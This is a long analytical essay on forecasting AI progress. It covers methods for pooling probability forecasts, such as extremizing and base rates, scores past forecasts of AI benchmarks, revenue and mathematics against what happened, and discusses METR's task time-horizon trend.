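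Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best algorithms did 60% better than the simple average of its control group, whose members worked alone without training, and 40% better than the other teams. The algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The project attributed gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teamwork or prediction markets. The algorithm added another 35% over unweighted averaging, but that comparison does not show how much of the gain came from extremizing and how much from the weights.

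The project also beat a prediction market inside the US intelligence community by 25–30%, according to AI Impacts, even though the analysts trading there had access to classified information.

Statistical adjustment helped much less when the forecasters were skilled. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition* reports that in the second year, the project put 60 superforecasters into five teams. The simple median of their forecasts was practically as accurate as the project's best algorithm, which used their forecasts and those of 1,200 other people. The company has an interest in this result, but other evidence supports it. One individual superforecaster beat the extremizing algorithm that year, and the algorithm's advantage over averaging was largest when the forecasters were ordinary volunteers.

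### Does extremizing work elsewhere?

Members of the project tested extremizing separately in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their model assumes that each person's log odds are the right log odds, shrunk towards zero by a common factor, plus a random error. Averaging the log odds reduces the random errors, and multiplying the average by a single number undoes the shrinkage. This multiplication is the same as raising the pooled odds to a power. The rule beat several widely used ones.

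The weakness of extremizing is that the right power is hard to choose in advance. Unless a set of forecasts is already perfectly calibrated, some power will improve its score in hindsight, but that power may be wrong for the next set. An expert interviewed by AI Impacts thought later data showed that extremizing had succeeded in the tournament by luck.

Metaculus provides a test on a different crowd. The table shows Brier scores for 847 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by 2021. Half of them had at least 78 forecasters.

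| Pooling rule | Every forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized with d = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

Extremizing made almost no difference to the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than any change of pooling rule.

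A power of 2.5 was probably too strong. On a slightly larger set of questions, a power of about 1.5 reduced the recency-weighted Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, but the analyst had picked the power that worked best on those same questions. A fairer test chose the power from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. On the most recent 200 or so questions, the extremized forecast was almost indistinguishable from the plain one. By Metaculus's own measure, its crowd forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so extremizing had little left to correct.

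*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that Metaculus's algorithm was the most accurate method on average in most of its comparisons. The algorithm weights forecasters by their records and adjusts the result. Its advantage over the community forecast may shrink on questions with many forecasters.

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a 2014 paper by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, explains why a pooled probability can be too close to 50%. One reason is that random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale, because a forecaster who should say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but can be far too low. Forecasts of 80% and 99%, for example, have a mean of 89.5%. This problem affects the mean but not the median, and arguably not the geometric mean of odds, which gives 95.2% here.

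The other reason affects all three rules. A sensible forecaster who knows only part of the evidence keeps her forecast nearer to 50% to allow for what she does not know. If ten forecasters each hold a different part of the evidence and all lean the same way, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which a coin is drawn at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the drawn coin land heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. If both saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it should be 4/5, because each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, from 1 to 2 and then to 4. The forecasts are identical in both cases,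 so nobody can tell from them alone whether to extremize.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar turned this idea into a formula for N forecasters. Each uses a share δ of all the relevant information, and any two have a fraction λ of their information in common. They measure probabilities on a scale that turns each one into a point on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The best pooled forecast on this scale is the forecasters' average multiplied by

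α = g √(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ].

If λ = 1, then g = 1 and α = 1, so the average needs no extremizing. The table shows how quickly α falls as overlap grows for ten forecasters who each use a tenth of the relevant information and whose average forecast is 60%.

| Information any two forecasters share | Multiplier α | Best pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 86% |
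| 50% | 1.9 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 61% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

The method can estimate how well informed forecasters are from how far their forecasts are from 50%, and how much information they share from how similar their forecasts are. In a test on 123 events, using early forecasts from 44 superforecasters, it had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the mean. The gain is modest, and it depends on the model's assumption that the event starts out with a 50% chance. The model also explains why extremizing helped superforecaster teams only a little, because they were well informed and shared what they found.

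### Which way is more extreme?

Extremizing away from 50% makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable starting point. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast because it is further from the usual rate, yet the standard formula treats 30% as more extreme. They define extremizing as moving the pooled forecast further from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any evidence.

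One argument for extremizing is that each forecaster's probability already includes the base rate. Averaging the forecasts therefore gives the base rate too much influence, and extremizing removes the excess. If forecasters share other evidence, averaging counts that evidence more than once too, and the best pooled forecast may be less extreme than the average.

An example based on one of their models shows both effects. Two analysts estimate the chance that a new borrower will default, and both would say 50% before seeing any data. Each then sees the outcomes of two similar loans. Under the model, the correct estimate is the number of defaults plus one, divided by the number of loans plus two. The analyst who sees two defaults therefore says 75%, and the one who sees one default and one repayment says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

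- If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four borrowers defaulted, and the right forecast is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 66.7%. The average needs extremizing.
- If one of the defaults was a loan they both saw, there were only three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. The average needs moving towards 50%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested a more flexible version of their method on about a million mortgages and 73,000 used cars, combining the outputs of three statistical and machine-learning models. This version was more accurate than existing pooling rules. The choice of starting point matters most for rare events, and both defaults and defective cars were rare.

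In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) looked for a rule that would hold up even if the forecasters' evidence overlapped in the least favourable way. They assumed that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. The best simple rule is then to move the average away from the starting point by a factor that grows with the number of forecasters, up to about 1.73. They proved this for estimates of quantities, but applying it to log odds is an extension. On 899 Metaculus questions, the log-odds version performed as well as the best power chosen in hindsight, with a Brier score of 0.111. The score improved to 0.106 with a starting point of 36%, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", although nobody could have known the exact share in advance.

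With a starting point B, also expressed as odds, the formula for extremizing becomes

pooled odds = B × (O / B)^d.

The pooled forecast from 1%, 10% and 50% is 9.4%. With d = 1.5, this step changes it to 3.2% if the starting point is 50%, 9.1% if it is 10%, and 19% if it is 2%. Depending on the starting point, the step can therefore cut the pooled forecast to about a third or double it.

### Bias, noise and information

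In the study that rebuilt the Good Judgment Project's algorithm, Satopää and colleagues also divided each pooling rule's gains into three parts: less bias (errors that lean the same way), less noise (random error), and better use of information scattered among the forecasters. They used four years of the project's forecasts on questions that were open for up to 180 days.

For untrained volunteers forecasting 30 days ahead, taking the mean of their probabilities reduced noise, which improved on the typical individual's Brier score by about 0.07. But the mean also pulled forecasts towards 50%, which added bias and lost information, cancelling about 0.02 of that gain. Averaging on the bell-curve scale, which is very similar to taking the geometric mean of odds, reduced noise by about as much without this loss, but it didn't correct the forecasters' own bias.

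Extremizing, the final adjustment step in the full algorithm, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the improvement in combining information, while the weights for recent and skilled forecasters reduced noise. Extremizing a plain average did about as well as the full algorithm. Among methods that did not need past results, a prediction market combined scattered information best, though the researchers could compare it only in the second year.

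The benefit depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. Close to the deadline, some forecasters see news before others, so pooling can combine different pieces of evidence. Months earlier, most people know about equally little, so there is little to combine. Extremizing still helped untrained volunteers at the longer horizons in the data, but mainly by correcting their bias toward 50%. It could also add noise there by treating random variation as information. For superforecasters, a plain average did as well as anything else except shortly before the deadline. The researchers suggest that people making long-range forecasts should first agree on a base rate and then average their forecasts.

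Extremizing forecasts of AI may make them worse. The case for extremizing at long range depends on forecasters having a particular bias, and AI forecasters may have a different one. Most tournament questions asked whether something would change within a few months, and usually it did not, so pushing low probabilities lower tended to help. Forecasters of AI have more often given too little probability to change.

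### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 2.3% probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, by 2025. Domain experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

The odds for the two forecasts are 0.0235 and 0.0941. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.0471, which is a probability of 4.5%. Extremizing this by raising the odds to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.0102, or about 1%. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%. The event happened, so the Brier scores, where 1 is the worst possible, are 0.89 for the mean, 0.91 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.98 for the extremized forecast. The domain experts' forecast alone would have scored 0.84.

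All the rules did badly because both groups' forecasts were far too low. A mean, a median or a geometric mean of odds lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so none of them could have given more than 8.6%. Extremizing can leave that range, but here it pushed the pooled forecast down. A lower starting point could have reversed this. If everyone had begun at 1%, for instance, the same power would have raised the pooled forecast from 4.5% to 9.2%.

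A defender of extremizing can reply that one question proves very little, that events with a probability of 1% do occur, and that people retell this case because the unlikely event happened. Extremizing is supposed to bring many small gains and an occasional large loss. Moving a forecast from 4.5% to 1% improves the Brier score by 0.002 when the event fails to happen and worsens it by 0.068 when it happens, so the change improves the average score if fewer than about 2.8% of such events (one in 36) occur. Even if 4.5% were the right probability, a set of 36 independent questions would contain no such event about 19% of the time, and extremizing would look like the better rule.

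The reply is correct about the Olympiad result, so the case against extremizing AI forecasts depends mainly on how people form them. Forecasters of AI read the same announcements and study the same benchmark charts, and participants in the XPT also spent months trying to persuade one another. Their evidence therefore overlaps heavily, which puts them near the bottom of the overlap table, where α is close to 1. They have also had no agreed starting point for events with no precedent, so nobody can say which direction is more extreme. Until someone shows on resolved AI questions that raising the odds to a fixed power would have helped, the geometric mean of odds without extremizing is the better default for people who have each considered all the evidence.

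### When the plain mean is right

The mean is the correct rule when forecasts rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. Suppose an analyst estimates the chance that AI will pass some milestone by 2030 under three scenarios. She gets 50% if companies keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate, 10% if a shortage of electricity slows them down and 1% if investment collapses. If exactly one scenario will occur and all three are equally likely, the probability of the milestone is

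⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 10% + ⅓ × 1% = 20.3%.

This is how probabilities add up. The geometric mean of odds would give 9.4%, which must be too low because the first scenario alone contributes 16.7%. If the analyst thinks the scenarios have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, she should use those as weights, which gives 33.1%.

Most forecasters allow for the chance that their favoured scenario is wrong, but some forecasts about AI come close to ignoring it. Suppose nine forecasters say 1% because they assume current methods will soon stop improving, and one says 50% because she assumes they will not. The mean is 5.9%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%. If all ten have weighed both possibilities, the lower figure is reasonable. If each has only worked out what follows from her own assumption, the ten forecasts amount to two conditional forecasts, and the pooled probability should depend on how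 likely each assumption is, not on how many people share it. With even odds on the two assumptions, it would be 25.5%. Organisers can find out which case they are in by asking each forecaster what probability she would give if her main assumption were false.

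## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most scored forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have been too low. The largest misses were about mathematics and company revenue, and superforecasters were usually further off than domain experts. Some forecasts were too high, including those of public concern about AI and several bold predictions by company leaders.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

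The record starts in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos and classify pictures altered to fool it.

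| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Only the score for robustness to attack, measured on altered pictures, was lower than forecast.

The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low because Google announced Minerva, a system that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier, on 29 June. But timing was not the only problem. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. Minerva reached the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

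In July 2022 Steinhardt added his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were near the middle of his range. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimates that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2% when they made it.

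Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This is thin evidence, because it covers two benchmarks and he was scoring himself. The XPT had also asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts against Metaculus's latest forecast for that year instead of a result. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Some of the gap between them and the experts may exist because, as Steinhardt suggests, the experts had heard about Minerva in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites his results as evidence about which types of forecaster predict AI best.

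### The XPT's resolved questions

Thirty-eight XPT questions have now resolved, four of them about AI benchmarks or the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY tests how well a system answers questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
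| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure counts as a yes-or-no forecast of something that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But all four outcomes followed from the rapid improvement of language models, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

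Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters made up for lower accuracy elsewhere with better forecasts on subjects such as climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

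In both fields, the experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The two groups' equal accuracy across a mix of subjects is a poor guide to which will be more accurate on AI alone.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", and it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute says these baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. AI benchmark scores, however, can jump suddenly. Before Minerva, the best MATH score had barely moved from 6.9% in ten months, so a trend line through the record scores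 would have been almost flat.

In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various risks by 2100, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have produced much the same long-run forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* expresses the hope that short-run accuracy will help to weight longer-run forecasts, but the XPT offers little support for that so far. The test is weak, though, since most of the 38 questions were not about AI and all resolved within three years. The institute plans to look again when the next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

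### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey expected faster progress than almost anyone else, and their benchmark forecasts were good. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI reports. RE-Bench tests open-ended machine learning engineering, and a human expert scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix faults in real software, Cybench uses problems from hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple office tasks on a computer. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

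| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

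The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. The o3 announcement alone accounted for more than half of the increase from 2% to 41%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish, so the median mixes forecasts made with and without that information.

On Cybench, some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the past trend. Others expected AI companies to keep high scores quiet, because a system that is good at hacking contests attracts scrutiny. They had also started from a record ten points out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected the score to climb quickly to its ceiling because companies train their models with that benchmark in mind. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, made a similar mistake. It forecast 85% by the middle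 of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Revenue was the largest error, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Many respondents had extrapolated from past growth of two to three times a year.

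Respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework.) On weapons, many respondents doubted that models could give useful help to people without expert training.

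Forecasts of public concern, by contrast, were too high, since concern rose only slightly. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses or safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made nearly the same error on revenue as the crowd. She forecast about $17 billion, only $1 billion more than the median. In a review of her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had answered a week before OpenAI announced o3.

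### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's panellists knew about reasoning models when they made their forecasts, but the forecasts were still too low. The table compares some of these forecasts with the results given by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, is also on the panel, and his forecasts were more bullish than most. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems.

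| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Public 50%, experts 75%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists 4% | 5.7% |

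On FrontierMath, AI systems passed the score experts had forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Some of the rise may come from repairs to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. But repairs alone could hardly explain a score of 94% when Todd had expected 32% by the end of 2026.

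The programming forecast failed almost at once. The experts answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of steady progress on such a small test could easily be wrong by 20 points, but Todd's later figure of 53% is far beyond that.

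The revenue forecast was off by less, and the forecast of AI's share of work was too low by less than two percentage points. LEAP's panellists also underestimated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Solving a famous open problem

No forecasts look worse than those about research mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

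In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, AI seems to have solved one of the seven problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. He adds that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

LEAP's panellists had answered a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, after AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median probability of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially assisting in solving one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd had said 7% by the end of 2027. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, although that question requires an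 AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

The experts' median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were close to what the historical rate alone implied. Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more is about 9% by the end of 2027 and about 19% by the end of 2030. Many of the more sceptical panellists argued from this base rate. Some also doubted that current methods could produce new concepts, as opposed to applying known techniques. The bullish panellists cited progress on FrontierMath and a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes, and the apparent solution came 20 months after he spoke.

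Some of the low forecasts reflect the prize's rules more than doubts about AI. The Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in print before it awards a prize, and several panellists said this made the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible. If the question follows the prize's timetable, a forecaster who gave a low probability for 2027 may score well even if the Navier–Stokes solution proves correct.

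Forecasters were still underestimating AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. In January, Cotra listed things she was about 80% sure AI would still be unable to do at the end of the year, including writing from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. By the summer she had concluded that this forecast was wrong, although she found the case more ambiguous on a closer look (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Todd attributes his own error partly to having expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

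### Who was too slow, and by how much?

In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the only group to overestimate it. He estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. He calls that only a little too optimistic, but taking up to three times as long as predicted is a large error for anyone planning around a date.

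He did not score every group on the same questions with a formal rule, so his ranking is a judgment. The XPT supports the main part of it, since superforecasters gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did. LEAP supports it less clearly, because Murphy and colleagues found that its experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. They found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. In both exercises, the two groups' forecasts were closer to each other than to what happened.

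The *AI 2027* scenario, like the company leaders' predictions, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. Todd reports that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points. He argues that progress at low scores is closer to multiplicative, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

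### What pooling repaired

Pooling removed much of the error specific to individual forecasters but little of the error they shared. The XPT's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but an equal-weighted average of the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts would have given the four AI outcomes a probability of only about 17%, because both groups underestimated them.

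The median forecast in the AI Digest's survey was more accurate on benchmarks than on revenue because some respondents' benchmark forecasts were too high and others were too low. Most respondents underestimated revenue, so the median was too low as well.

A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, but about 23% of the experts had a median of at least 90%, so each of them gave a score that high at least a one in two chance. Averaging all the experts' distributions, which is called a linear pool, would have given it a probability of at least 11%, even if everybody else had ruled it out. Readers would have learned from the pool that the benchmark might be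 nearly finished by 2030, but not that this would happen in 2026.

The errors of company leaders went the other way, so adding their forecasts to the pool might have helped. But many of them have given slogans or vague dates instead of probabilities, and nobody has checked in advance how much weight their forecasts deserve. Including them would also bring in optimism that comes from their commercial interests.

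### Is the sample biased?

Sceptics can object that the forecasts people score are not typical, and this is a fair concern about questions that resolve early. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. At the end of 2026, about 15 milestones will have happened, all of them years before the median date. Anybody who looked only at those 15 would conclude that the forecasters always predicted dates that were too late. The forecasts that were too early can't be identified until the end of 2030.

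This problem affects several of the most striking comparisons, including the LEAP forecasts of FrontierMath in 2030 and the researchers' date of 2054. If AI had made no progress on FrontierMath since 2025, the forecast for 2030 would still be open and nobody would be citing it.

Questions with a fixed date that has already passed avoid the problem, as long as someone scores all of them. Steinhardt's first round, the XPT and the AI Digest survey include twelve such benchmark forecasts. Eight were clearly or moderately too low, two were nearly exact but slightly low (RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025), and two were too high (SWE-bench Verified and the altered pictures). The twelve are not independent, because MATH and MMLU appear twice and language models drove most of the results. Still, the tendency to underestimate progress remains when questions that resolved early are excluded, though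 it is smaller than the headline examples suggest.

The choice of benchmarks may bias the sample too. Researchers build benchmarks around things that AI does badly, and companies then work to raise the scores. Broader sets of questions have given a different answer, at least in the past. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays, and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right". A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, cited in Open Philanthropy's review of Metaculus forecasts on AI (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

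These older results show that forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Most of them predate the rapid gains that began with Minerva and, later, with reasoning models, so they cannot show that the recent errors are a selection effect. But they suggest that the misses since 2022 may come from one or two large surprises, each of which made dozens of forecasts wrong.

A different choice of forecasts can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had resolved five by September 2026. Four were wrong because they were too early: that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold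 medal came true. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are no more representative than a list of broken benchmarks. However, three of the four misses are about AI doing people's jobs, whereas the benchmark forecasts are about AI passing tests.

There is therefore good evidence that forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark scores since 2021, and fairly good evidence that they underestimate the revenue of AI companies, an error that appeared in the AI Digest survey, LEAP and *AI 2027*. The evidence that they underestimate AI's effects on jobs or public opinion is weak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead. These would give a fairer sample if their organisers fixed the questions in advance, scored every one at its deadline and included measures that AI companies do not train for.

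## Do detailed models of AI progress beat trend lines?

A forecaster can extend a line through past measurements of AI progress, or build a model of what drives that progress and run it forward. Detailed models have not yet proved more accurate. Since 2024, AI has progressed faster than trend lines fitted to the whole record predicted. The best-known models have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others, and the newest of them assigned almost no probability to a speed-up that outside evaluators reported three months later.

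### METR's trend line

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. Each AI system tries every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% (or 80%) chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

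In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows the doubling times before and after the revision, and the yearly growth that the revised figures imply.

| Models released from | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
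| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the revised tasks. Another year of growth would bring that to about 19, 37 or 93 hours, depending on where the trend line starts. Extrapolating therefore still requires a judgment about which trend to use.

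Part of the change came from using a new set of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the AI systems are the same. METR considers the new set better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

Forecasters can also be wrong to expect a speed-up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly strong arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 up to that point, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but by much less than those arguments suggested.

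The measurements have since become too noisy to show which line is right. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the old trend's 20 hours or less. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) judged the forecast much too low. But the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon with the three revised doubling times gives 7, 8 and 9.6 hours for a model released two and a half months later, all within that interval.

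The problem is a shortage of long tasks. The revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Why the scale matters

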